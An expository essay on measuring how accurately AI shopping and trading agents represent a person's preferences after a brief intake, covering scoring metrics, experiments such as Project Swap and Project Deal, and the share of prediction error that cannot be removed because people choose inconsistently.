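# How well an AI agent can represent a person's preferences after a short intake, and how much of the error cannot be removed

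## What an agent has to represent, and how the match is scored

AI agents are software systems that search, compare, negotiate and buy on a person's behalf, with little or no supervision. Economists call that person the principal. The classic worry about human agents, such as brokers, is that they have their own interests and neglect the principal's. An AI agent may have no interests of its own and still do the wrong thing, because people find it hard to put everything they want into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but never mentioned.

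In a smaller, invented example, Ruth brings a novel she has finished to a book swap at her office. She chats with an agent for five minutes about what she likes to read, and the agent then tries to trade the novel for something she will enjoy while she gets back to work. The example closely resembles Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment in which the AI company's employees traded books through agents. How well the agent represented Ruth depends on what preferences she had and which version of them it is judged against.

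### What the agent has to learn

The *intake* is the conversation, questionnaire or written instruction from which the agent learns what the person wants before it acts. Ruth's intake is her five-minute chat. People also use an intake to choose the agent's style. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier marketplace where agents haggled on Slack, a participant named Rowan asked for an agent that would negotiate like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Only the person's preferences between outcomes matter here.

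Economists describe that part with a *preference relation*, which records for every pair of books whether Ruth likes one better or likes both equally. Collins's *Rationality*, an introduction to how economists use that word, bases the basic analysis of consumer choice on two assumptions about this relation. Completeness means that Ruth can compare any two books. Transitivity means that if she prefers the first book to the second and the second to the third, she also prefers the first to the third. If both hold, her preferences can be written as a single list from best to worst, possibly with ties.

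Even a short list contains many comparisons. Five books make 10 pairs, ten make 45, and a hundred make 4,950. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on how AI agents may change markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that nobody could practically rank the whole Netflix catalogue for an agent, even with a ranking already in their head. They also expect the difficulty to vary with the task. Someone selling a house mostly trades price against speed, while a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things. Choosing books is closer to the buyer's task. In five minutes Ruth can mention a few authors and a pet hate, and the agent has to guess the rest.

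A *utility* is a number attached to each option so that a preferred option always gets a higher number. According to the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, such numbers exist for a finite set of options, such as Ruth's five books, exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive. A ranking alone does not show how much better one book is than the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, devised formal tools to represent the strength of preferences on an interval scale. On such a scale, the gaps between numbers are meaningful but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius.

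The usual way to measure the gaps is to ask about gambles. Suppose Ruth's favourite is worth 10 to her, her second choice 6 and her least favourite 3. The second choice is then three sevenths of the way up from the bottom, so she would be just as happy to receive it for certain as to hold a ticket that gives her the favourite with probability 3/7 and the least favourite otherwise. Hardly anyone will answer questions like that about a paperback, so in most intakes the agent has to infer strength of preference from tone and emphasis.

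An agent can learn about Ruth from two kinds of evidence. *Stated preference* is what she says she wants, such as long historical novels with no dragons. *Revealed preference* is what her choices show, such as the last ten library books she borrowed. Choices only reveal a preference if they are consistent. If Ruth takes a certain book from a table of five, she should still take it when some of the other four are removed. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* restates a textbook result that one complete preference relation can explain her choices from every possible table if and only if they meet this condition and a companion rule for ties.

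Ellis and Huang designed an experiment around this contrast. They had 267 American adults each make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf, with at least a minute on the writing page. One agent received only the 13 choices, another received only the written instructions, and both had to predict the person's choices in 13 new pairs.

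### Choosing a target

The *target* is what we score the agent against. "What Ruth wants" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as things an AI system might align with, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) says the AI literature often confuses them. For Gabriel, the practical difficulty is whether the agent should do what the user intends or what is good for the user.

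Three targets matter most for an agent running an errand. One is the choice the person would make now, such as the book Ruth would pick up if she were at the table herself. Researchers can observe this choice easily, and it corresponds naturally to revealed preference.

Another possible target is the choice Ruth would make after reflection. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, summarises Gabriel's version of this idea as what a person would want if they were rational and informed. No one can observe that directly, but asking Ruth again after she has read the first chapter of each book would come closer to it.

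The last is satisfaction afterwards, meaning how glad Ruth is that she got the book once she has read it. This is arguably what she cares about, but it cannot by itself show whether the agent's pick was the best one. Ruth reads only one book, and her rating of it in September gives no information about the four she left behind.

The three can easily differ. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect their values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preferences as layered across time horizons, with no clear answer to which layer should have authority. An agent that gives Ruth the thriller she would have picked matches her choice now, but in September she may think it should have given her the Russian novel.

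Researchers cannot determine which target is right by collecting more data. Gabriel argues more generally that studying what people choose cannot by itself show what ought to happen, since their choices may be mistaken. In practice, researchers use the most convenient target, which is a choice or ranking that the person makes within an hour or so of the intake. Ellis and Huang used the 13 later choices, and did not tell people that these would serve as the test, so that nobody would choose to fit their own instructions. Such a target seems reasonable for lotteries, where there is little to learn between choosing and being paid, but it is more questionable for books and much more so for houses. A score cannot be interpreted unless its target is named, because the same agent may do well on one target and badly on another.

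### Pair agreement and match rate

*Pair agreement* is the share of pairs of options that agent and person put in the same order. It needs a ranking from each of them and no utilities. Statisticians more often report Kendall's tau, which subtracts the share of pairs in the opposite order from the share in the same order. If there are no ties, every pair that is not in the same order is in the opposite one, and so

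tau = agreement − (1 − agreement) = 2 × agreement − 1.

Full agreement gives a tau of 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. An agent that orders the books at random gets 50% of the pairs right on average, which is a tau of 0. The 61% that Anthropic reported for its five-minute chats is equivalent to a tau of 0.22.

Random orders score 50% on average, but individual scores vary, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points for ten books and about 20 for five. An agent that scores 61% for one person on ten books could well have been guessing, but an average of 61% over many people is much harder to explain by chance.

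The *match rate*, the measure Ellis and Huang used, is the share of a person's actual choices that the agent predicts correctly. When every choice is between two options, it amounts to pair agreement on the pairs the researchers asked about, so it depends on which pairs they chose. Two of the 13 pairs in the Ellis and Huang test were easy because one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payment. If people do pick the plainly better lottery, an agent that knew nothing about the person but got those two pairs right and guessed the other 11 at random would score about 58%.

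Fifty percent is often too low a baseline for a match rate, because people resemble one another and an agent can do well by predicting what most people would say. A match rate measures knowledge of the individual only to the extent that it exceeds what the agent would have scored without the intake. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su (2026) had 46 adults answer 25 questions about dilemmas after an hour's interview with a language model. Su compared predictions from the interview transcripts with two baselines: a model that had no information about the person, and the majority's answer. No part of the interview produced predictions that were reliably better than either baseline, though the same predictions might have looked good compared with chance.

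### Regret

Pair agreement and match rate count every mistake equally. *Regret* measures how much worse the agent's pick is for the person than the best available pick. Computing it requires utilities.

The five books on Ruth's table, labelled a, b, c, d and e, are worth 10, 6, 5, 4 and 3 to her. She loves a and finds the rest acceptable. After the intake, one agent ranks them a c b e d. It reverses b and c, and d and e, so it gets 8 of 10 pairs right. Another agent ranks them b c a d e. It wrongly puts b and c above a, and also gets 8 of 10 pairs right. The two agents have the same pair agreement, but the first picks a, with a regret of 0, while the second picks b, with a regret of 4.

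A regret of 4 is meaningful only relative to a scale, because multiplying all of Ruth's utilities by ten would describe the same preferences. We can compare it with the regret of an agent that picks at random. The five books are worth 5.6 on average, so a random pick has an expected regret of 4.4. The second agent gets 80% of pairs right, but its regret is only slightly lower than that.

| Agent's order | Pairs right | Tau | Regret with all five books on offer | Regret once a has gone |
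|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c b e d | 8 of 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| b c a d e | 8 of 10 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 |
| a e d c b | 4 of 10 | −0.2 | 0 | 3 |
| Random (average) | 5 of 10 | 0 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

The agent in the third row scores worse than guessing on pairs but still picks the best book, because it ranks that book first and all the others in reverse order. The last column shows what each agent picks if someone else has already taken a. The first agent now picks c even though b is available, while the second agent, which looked so poor before, makes the best available choice.

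Regret thus depends on which books are on offer, so a single regret figure applies only to one set of available books. Regret is the better measure for an agent that chooses once from a full shelf. A trading agent does not know which books will be left on its turn, so more of the list matters, and pair agreement is a fair summary of how much of the list it has right. Even then, the two measures can disagree. If each agent had to choose between two of the five books picked at random, the first agent's average regret would be 0.2 and the second's 0.9, because the second agent's mistakes all involve the book Ruth cares most about.

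Any count of correct predictions has the same problem. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies agents that report to a user, who then decides whether to delegate to them. The experiment asked each agent to predict how the user would respond to its possible reports. One way of scoring this was a hit rate, which counted a prediction as a hit if both of its numbers were within 0.10 of the truth. In one format the agent hit 66.7% of the time. Repeating the best single answer in every situation would have hit 73.0% of the time, although the gap was small enough to be chance. *The Confidence Game* relies instead on a payoff-based score, because a hit rate treats a miss that loses no payoff the same as a decisive one.

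Changing the target can also reverse which of the two agents scores better, even though neither agent's ranking changes. Suppose Ruth reads a chapter of each book and finds that she loves b, so a and b swap places and utilities. Scored against this choice after reflection, the first agent gets 7 of 10 pairs right and has a regret of 4, while the second gets 9 of 10 right and has a regret of 0.

### The full-information benchmark

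In a market, regret against Ruth's favourite book is too strict a standard for the agent, because other people want books too. Suppose Tom is also at the swap, and only books a and b are left for the two of them. Book a is worth $10 to Ruth and $9 to Tom, and b is worth $6 to Ruth and $2 to Tom. The total value is $12 if Ruth gets a and Tom gets b, and $15 if they get the opposite books. Agents that knew everything about both people and aimed for the highest total would therefore give Ruth b, her second choice. Her regret would be $4 even though nobody had misjudged her preferences.

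The *full-information benchmark* is the outcome that agents would reach if they knew how each person ranks every option. It separates losses due to other people's preferences, which no agent can remove, from losses due to agents trading badly or not knowing what the people they represent want. If the actual swap gives Ruth option a and Tom option b, the market scores 12 out of a possible 15, or 80% of the benchmark. Ruth does better in this swap than she would at the benchmark, so it makes little sense to apply the benchmark to one participant at a time.

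*Choose Your Agent* (2026) uses the benchmark in a negotiation game. Participants traded chips and had access, in different rounds, to an AI adviser, a coach, or a delegate that traded for them and that they could not overrule. One yardstick was a "theoretical optimum", calculated by linear programming (a method for finding the highest total within fixed limits) as if every player's valuations were public.

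Calculating the benchmark is less straightforward outside a game. Adding Ruth's and Tom's utilities requires a common unit, and dollars are a debatable one if Tom is much richer. Rankings alone can't be added. Both prefer a to b, so either division of the books leaves one of them with a second choice, and whoever computes the benchmark needs another rule to choose between the divisions. The calculation also requires everyone's complete ranking. That is feasible for ten books, but Shahidi and colleagues describe complete rankings as demanding for people to produce and costly to collect at scale. The benchmark also depends on a target, as any score does, because Ruth may rank the options differently before and after she has read a chapter.

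Delegated agents fall short of this optimum, and there are several possible reasons:

- The agent may misread what Ruth said or draw the wrong inference from it, which Shahidi and colleagues call the agent's "synthesis limits".
- Ruth may be unable to specify her preferences fully or consistently, which they call the principal's "articulation limits".
- The intake may never touch on something that she could easily have told the agent.
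- The agent may know her taste and still bargain badly.
- A company that supplies the agent may steer it towards its own interests.
- Ruth may waver, and put the same two books in a different order on Tuesday than she did on Monday.
- She may have no ranking between two books, without liking them equally.
- She may have had no preference about a book until somebody asked her.

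## What agents achieve from a few minutes of conversation

Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, directly measured how much an agent learns from a short chat. Employees at six of the company's offices each brought a book to give away and talked for about five minutes with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about what they like to read. A Claude agent then represented each employee on an open trading floor, where it pitched, haggled and struck deals with the other agents. The aim was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy.

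To score the agents, Anthropic also had the participants rank ten books. An agent's ranking put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as its participant's ranking, which Anthropic calls "surprisingly good" for such a short conversation.

### What 61% is worth

These agents put about 27 of the 45 pairs in the right order and about 18 in the wrong order. An agent that guessed would get 22 or 23 right on average, roughly five fewer.

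It is hard to picture what five pairs mean to someone who just wants a good book, but a simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose that Ruth's utilities for the books follow a bell curve, that the agent's scores for the same books do too, and that the correlation between them is r. Then

pair agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians, and an agreement of 61% corresponds to an r of about 0.34. In this model, r is also the share of the possible gain that Ruth receives if the agent picks the book it ranks highest. If a random book is worth 5 to her on average and her favourite is worth 10, the agent's pick is worth about 6.7. To raise that to 9, the agent would have to get about 80% of pairs right.

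The model spreads the agent's mistakes evenly over the list. A real agent might make fewer mistakes at the top, because people are likely to spend their five minutes talking about the books they love.

Individual scores also vary widely around the 61% average. Even if every chat were equally informative, about one person in six would get an agent that scored below 50% on their ten books, because ten books is such a small sample, and Ruth can't tell whether she is one of those people.

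The chat should also be credited only with the improvement over ranking the books by general popularity. Su's hour-long interviews did not reliably beat a similar baseline, although taste in books may be easier to infer than answers to dilemmas. But the ceiling for the agent's accuracy is below 100%, because people do not always rank the same books the same way twice.

### Poor knowledge or poor trading

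Anthropic reports that the agents traded well once trading began. The market still fell short, mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants they represented.

Suppose Ruth values book a at $10 and book b at $6, while Tom values a at $9 and b at $2. If Ruth brought a and Tom brought b, they should swap, with Tom also paying Ruth between $4 and $7. This would raise the total value from $12 to $15.

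Tom's agent might miss the swap because it wrongly concludes from the chat that he would enjoy b nearly as much as a, and values b at $7. On that estimate, Tom gains only $2 from swapping, while Ruth's agent needs at least $4, so his agent reasonably declines. Alternatively, Tom's agent might have all his values right but refuse to pay more than $3. The market loses $3 in both cases, but a better negotiator would help only in the second.

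A researcher who has everyone's true values can separate these losses by finding the best set of trades given what the agents believed. The difference in value between that set and the actual trades is the loss from trading badly, and the difference between that set and the full-information benchmark is the loss from knowing too little.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft, studies roughly the reverse situation, in which agents know what people want and have to find it. In its simulated market, assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and contractors. Each synthetic customer has a stated request, such as a restaurant that serves agua fresca and empanadas and has free parking. The assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, considers their proposals and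 pays. Because it doesn't have to infer the customer's tastes from conversation, most of its errors must come from searching, negotiating and choosing.

The leading models of October 2025 could come close to the best possible total welfare only when search worked ideally, and their performance dropped sharply as the market grew. All of them also strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. Such an agent could agree with its customer about every pair of restaurants and still leave the customer with a large regret, because it accepts an offer before comparing the alternatives.

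The agents in Project Swap traded well despite knowing little about people's preferences, while those in *Magentic Marketplace* often failed to use the information they had. It is hard to say how much of this difference is due to progress in the models, which had nearly a year to improve between the two experiments, because an office book swap presumably also requires less searching than a city's restaurants. I would be cautious about applying either result to small markets, but Anthropic's suggests that a better intake would now help more there than better haggling.

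Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions for the agents. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is consistent with the finding that the agents mainly lacked information, because a strong negotiator can gain at another person's expense. If Tom's agent talks Ruth's agent down from $7 to $4, Tom gains $3, Ruth loses $3, and the total is still $15.

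### Worse deals, similar satisfaction

Project Deal, the earlier marketplace on Slack, gives more detail on what a stronger model is worth. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each interview took less than ten minutes. Each person had a budget of $100, and the agents did not consult them after trading began. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

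Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to use Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. All four runs used the same interviews, so any systematic difference between Opus and Haiku comes from the agent, not the intake. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model made no difference.

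| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |
| People who ranked this model's run higher | 17, against 11 for Haiku | 0.345 |

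The median item sold for $12, so a couple of dollars is a noticeable share of the price. In the most striking case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the price gaps may be overstated, because it did not assign deals at random and Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

Bargaining instructions made much less difference. Some participants asked for a friendly agent because they would be dealing with colleagues, while one told his to lowball at first. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and judge who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers who had done so got roughly $6 more per item sold, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the effect fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for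 aggressive bargaining did not pay less. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents affects performance.

Instructions can still matter when they include information about what the person wants. "Negotiate hard" gives the agent no such information, but asking prices do, and they explained most of the $6.

The purchase that drew the most attention was a snowboard. One participant came to collect his goods and found that his agent had bought the exact model he already owned. Anthropic was reasonably impressed that the agent had inferred his taste so accurately from so little. If he had ranked the items on sale by how much he liked them, this purchase might well have counted in the agent's favour. But the agent lacked the information that he already owned the snowboard. The value of a snowboard depends on whether the buyer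 already has one, and a ranking of items considered one at a time cannot capture that.

Participants were broadly satisfied with how their agents had represented them, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

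The evidence for this conclusion is rather weak. Only 28 people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred what Opus got them. At least 20 would have had to prefer it for the result to be significant on the usual test, so the survey could have missed a fairly clear preference for Opus.

Even a much larger survey would be a poor measure of how well an agent had represented someone, because people usually rate a purchase without knowing what else was on offer or what a better agent would have paid. Participants in Project Deal saw the results of all four runs side by side, which an ordinary user never would. But they filled in the survey before exchanging anything, so they were rating a list of deals before they had used any of the goods.

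Other things also affect satisfaction ratings. Anthropic had supplied the $100, and the agents were often funny, which could earn an agent a high rating even if it knew hardly anything about the person. In addition, 17 of the 69 participants did not finish the survey, and they may have included some of the less enthusiastic ones.

### Written descriptions from a wider group

Both of Anthropic's experiments used volunteers from one company, who are probably better than most people at telling Claude what they want. The goods were cheap, so participants had little reason to be thorough in the intake, and it is unclear whether people would say more or less if they were buying a car. The 61% was also measured against only one target, a ranking based on interest, so it doesn't show whether anyone enjoyed the book they took home.

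*AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025) used a larger sample and a different kind of good. The researchers recruited 781 people through Prolific, a website where people do small research tasks for pay. For the intake, participants imagined that a friend was choosing Prolific tasks for them and wrote a short explanation of what the friend should look for and avoid. One ruled out anything that needed a webcam and most tasks longer than 20 minutes. Another asked to avoid animals, because an earlier task had shown upsetting material without a warning.

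Participants then ranked 50 realistic tasks, which paid $10 to $20 an hour and took 5 to 45 minutes. They earned a bonus if their description fitted the ranking well.

A language model turned each description into utilities by means of gambles, much like the ones that Ruth would never have sat through:

1. The participant's own top-ranked task gets a utility of 1.
2. The model reads the description and picks the task that fits it worst, which gets a utility of 0.
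3. For every other task, the model estimates how likely the favourite would have to be, in a gamble between those two, for the participant to like the gamble and the task equally. That probability is the task's utility.

The participant answers none of these questions, so 50 utilities take no more of their time than one. However, the procedure also gives the model the participant's real favourite, which the description may leave out. Its accuracy therefore depends on more than what people can convey in a paragraph.

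Rusak and colleagues compared the model's order with the participant's order, leaving out the favourite. The remaining 49 tasks make 1,176 pairs, and a random order reverses 588 of them on average. The model's orders reversed clearly fewer, but could still be much better. Chance matters less here than it did with ten books, because the share of pairs that a random order reverses has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points instead of 12.

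The participants' own rankings were unreliable. The website showed the 50 tasks in random order, and fully sorting such a list takes about 39 moves on average, even if every move is well chosen. The final rankings were only about 19 moves away from the starting order. Most participants moved their favourites to the top, sometimes moved a few tasks they disliked to the bottom, and left much of the middle roughly where it was.

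This lowers the maximum score any agent could achieve. If a person correctly picks out and orders their ten favourite tasks but leaves the other 40 shuffled, the agent can match the ranking only by chance on the pairs among those 40, which make up 780 of the 1,225 pairs among all 50 tasks. Even an agent that knew the person's true order perfectly would score about 68%.

The problem persisted when the stakes were higher. In a companion study, MBA students had days to rank 31 assignments that would determine their projects for the semester, but they still left their lists under-sorted.

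The model's order tended to be closer to the participant's when the participant had made more moves, with a correlation of −0.38 between the number of moves and the number of reversed pairs. Rusak and colleagues think this suggests that the comparison understates the model's accuracy, because careful rankings are better evidence of what people want. That is plausible, but people who rank carefully may also write better descriptions, which would produce the same correlation.

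The importance of mistakes in the middle of a ranking depends on how the ranking is used. Rusak and colleagues simulated groups of 50 people who took turns, in random order, to claim their favourite remaining task. More than 90% of people got a task from their own top 15, so mistakes about the order of tasks 25 and 26 would rarely have changed what anyone received.

They went on to compare three ways of assigning tasks when each task can go to only one person:

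- **Taking turns**, as above, using the participants' own rankings. Economists call this random serial dictatorship.
- **A job application game**, in which everyone applies for a single task and a draw decides between rival applicants. Only 23% of participants applied for the task they had ranked first, presumably because they expected competition. An agent that learned only from their applications would get many of their favourites wrong.
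- **The Hylland-Zeckhauser mechanism**, which gives everyone an equal budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting particular tasks. It needs to know how strongly people prefer one task to another, so it used the model's utilities.

In simulated markets where many people wanted the same tasks, the Hylland-Zeckhauser mechanism produced substantially higher total welfare. However, Rusak and colleagues measured welfare with the same utilities that the mechanism had used to assign the tasks. If the model wrongly inferred that someone hates surveys about politics, the mechanism would steer that person away from them, and this would count as a success. The researchers acknowledge this and cite the model's agreement with people's top-ranked tasks as partial reassurance.

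A follow-up experiment provides a better check. Two days later, 704 of the participants returned and chose between the tasks that the three methods had assigned them, without knowing which method had assigned which. They compared at most three tasks instead of sorting 50. Some saw only two, because two methods had picked the same task or the application game had assigned them none.

Participants tended to choose the task from the application game, which had often given them their first choice, when tastes in a market differed widely, and the tasks from the other two methods when tastes were similar and competition was heavy. A short description therefore seems to be enough to find people a task they would choose over the result of their own application, at least in a crowded market. The experiment cannot show how accurate the utilities were, because the Hylland-Zeckhauser mechanism differed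 from the other two methods in its rules as well as its source of information, and good rules may have made up for mediocre guesses about what people wanted.

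## Which errors can be removed and which cannot

The agents in Project Swap put 61% of pairs in the right order and got the other 39% wrong. A better model would prevent some of those mistakes, and a better chat would prevent others. Some would remain even if the agent knew Ruth's taste perfectly, because she does not always choose the same book from the same pair.

### Splitting the error into three parts

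We can separate these mistakes by imagining two predictors. A *perfect reader* has the same intake as the agent, knows everything about how people in general choose, and draws the best possible conclusions. A *perfect expert* knows everything about Ruth's preferences, including how often she would pick each book if she faced the same pair many times. Even the expert can't foresee which book she will pick on a particular occasion.

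Under 0-1 loss, a wrong prediction costs 1 and a right one costs 0, so the average loss is simply the share of choices that a predictor gets wrong. Calling that share E,

E(agent) = [E(agent) − E(reader)] + [E(reader) − E(expert)] + E(expert).

The first bracket is the *agent error*, the second is the *information gap*, and the last term is the *irreducible error*. By construction, they add up to the total error, and none of them can be negative. No agent can do better on average than the best possible predictor with the same intake, so the agent error is at least zero. The information gap is also at least zero, because extra information never makes the best possible predictor worse.

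If a predictor correctly concludes that Ruth will choose book a over book b with probability p, it should predict the more likely book, and it will be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). E(reader) is the average of this error probability when p is based on the intake, and E(expert) is the average when p is based on Ruth's full preferences.

In a hypothetical example, Ruth has a usual favourite in most pairs of options, but she chooses it more consistently in some pairs than in others.

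| Share of pairs | How often Ruth picks her usual favourite | Irreducible error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 3 points |
| 25% | 70% | 7.5 points |
| 15% | 50% (she has no usual favourite) | 7.5 points |

The expert always predicts the usual favourite and is right 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 82% of the time. The other 18 points are irreducible. Suppose the agent scores 61% and a perfect reader of the same chat would score 68%. Then 7 points are agent error and 14 are information gap. A better model could raise the score to at most 68% with this chat, and a longer chat could raise it to at most 82%. Nearly half of the agent's mistakes are irreducible, even though Ruth is sure of her taste in most pairs.

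Log loss also takes the agent's confidence into account. If the agent gave probability q to the book that Ruth went on to choose, its loss is −log₂ q bits, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. The average loss again has three parts:

average log loss = D(reader ‖ agent) + I(choice; preferences | intake) + H(choice | preferences).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the agent's extra loss from having probabilities that differ from the perfect reader's. H is the entropy, the uncertainty about Ruth's choice that remains even for the expert. In the example it is 0.54 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. The middle term is the conditional mutual information, the information about the choice that is in Ruth's preferences but not in the intake. The formula assumes that the intake holds no clues to the choice beyond what the expert already knows.

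The size of the information gap can depend on which of the two losses is used. Suppose the perfect reader gives Ruth a 70% chance of picking the Russian novel over the thriller, and that full knowledge of her preferences would change this to either 90% or 50%, with equal probability. The Russian novel would still be a best guess in either case, so the gap is zero under 0-1 loss. Under log loss, it is about 0.15 bits. The missing information wouldn't help an agent that only has to pick a book, but it could help one that has to decide whether to check with Ruth first.

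### How often people agree with themselves

Asking people the same question twice shows roughly how well a perfect expert would do. *Self-consistency*, written r, is how often a person gives the same answer both times.

On a pair where Ruth picks her usual favourite with probability p, she gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². The expert is right with probability p. The two are easier to compare in terms of d = 2p − 1, which is 0 when Ruth might as well toss a coin and 1 when she never wavers:

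self-consistency = (1 + d²)/2

best accuracy = (1 + d)/2

The next step is to average over all the pairs. Because d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never greater than d, so the best accuracy is at least r. The average of d also cannot exceed the square root of the average of d², which equals √(2r − 1). Therefore

r ≤ best accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2r − 1))/2.

If r is 80%, the best possible accuracy is between 80% and 88.7%. It is 80% if Ruth always makes the same choice on 60% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 40%, and 88.7% if she is equally inconsistent on every pair. In the invented example, r is 76.3%, so the formula gives a range of 76.3% to 86.3% for the expert's accuracy, and the true figure is 82%.

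The expert can predict Ruth's new answer better than her own previous answer does, because the expert always picks her usual favourite, while her previous answer was just as erratic as the new one.

The formula assumes that Ruth answers afresh each time and that her preferences stay the same. If she repeats her first answer from memory, r will be too high, and if her preferences change between the two questions, r will be too low.

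People waver often on some choices and hardly at all on others. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries, and repeated ten of the pairs several times without warning, with other questions in between. In one "easy" pair, the first lottery paid 23 or 30 tokens with equal chances, and the second paid 5 tokens three times out of four and 31 otherwise. In one "hard" pair, the first lottery paid 38 tokens three times out of four and 77 otherwise, and the second paid 16 or 94 with equal chances. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar, and the students were paid for only one randomly selected round, so they had no reason to vary their answers as a hedge.

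Over three identical repetitions, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one pair. Between 39% and 51% changed their answer on each of the four hard pairs, compared with at most 6% on each of the other six. A student who changed their answer to a pair gave one answer twice and the other once, so only one of the three possible comparisons between their answers matched. Self-consistency, the share of comparisons that matched across all students, was about 66% to 74% on the hard pairs, with an average just under 70%. Even a perfect expert would therefore have scored somewhere between 70% and 81% on them.

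Ellis and Huang included these four hard pairs, converted to dollars, among the 13 choices they gave their agent, and tested it mostly on slight variations of them. The agent matched 99% of people's choices on easy pairs and 69% on hard ones. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and somewhat different lotteries, but the agent's score on hard pairs may have been either close to the maximum or 12 points short of it. Self-consistency alone isn't enough to tell which.

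Researchers disagree about why people waver. One possibility is that their mood or attention changes between questions. To test this, Agranov and Ortoleva later asked students the same questions three times in a row and told them about the repetition. Mood should hardly change in that time, yet 71% gave different answers to at least one question. When the students could pay a token to have a computer flip a coin for them, 29% did so at least once. Most of those who had changed their answers between consecutive repetitions said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge. In a follow-up, half of the participants switched even when the stakes were ten times higher. People also wavered over whether to take money now or later and how to divide it with others.

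In a later experiment, reported in *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) let people randomise between a lottery and a fixed amount of money. Most people did so in most questions, and over a wide range of amounts, so wavering isn't confined to options that are almost equally good. But Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures*, which used an experiment designed to distinguish between explanations for this mixing, found that most of it came from ordinary random variation in choice. Only a small part came from a taste for hedging and from incomplete preferences, under which people can't rank some options.

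Self-consistency works slightly differently for ratings. If Ruth's ratings of the same film vary around her average with variance v, no predictor can have an average squared error below v. The average squared difference between two of her ratings of that film is 2v, because both vary. So if an agent predicts her ratings as well as her own earlier ratings do, its average squared error is twice the minimum.

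Researchers who build recommender systems have studied this noise at least since Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, a study of users of a commercial film site, uses the term "magic barrier" for the lowest error any algorithm could achieve. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) compared three simple recommenders on film trailers that people had rated several times. One predicted a person's average rating of the trailer, another their first rating, and the third always predicted 3. The recommender that used first ratings could come out best or worst, depending on which of the repeated ratings served as the test.

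The barrier is also uncertain, because researchers have to estimate it from the same erratic ratings. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) argues that this makes systems near the barrier impossible to tell apart. A small reported improvement in such a system may be due only to chance in the test data.

### Why normalised accuracy can mislead

Researchers often divide an agent's accuracy by people's self-consistency, which gives the *normalised accuracy*. For example, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that earlier interview-based agents reached 85% of participants' own consistency on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Those agents could be more than 15% short of the best possible accuracy, because self-consistency is only the lower end of the range for that accuracy. In the invented example, a perfect expert would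 have a normalised accuracy of 82/76.3, or 107%.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and asked them the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart. The participants gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used each person's interview and answers to other questions to predict their original survey answers, and got 72.8% right.

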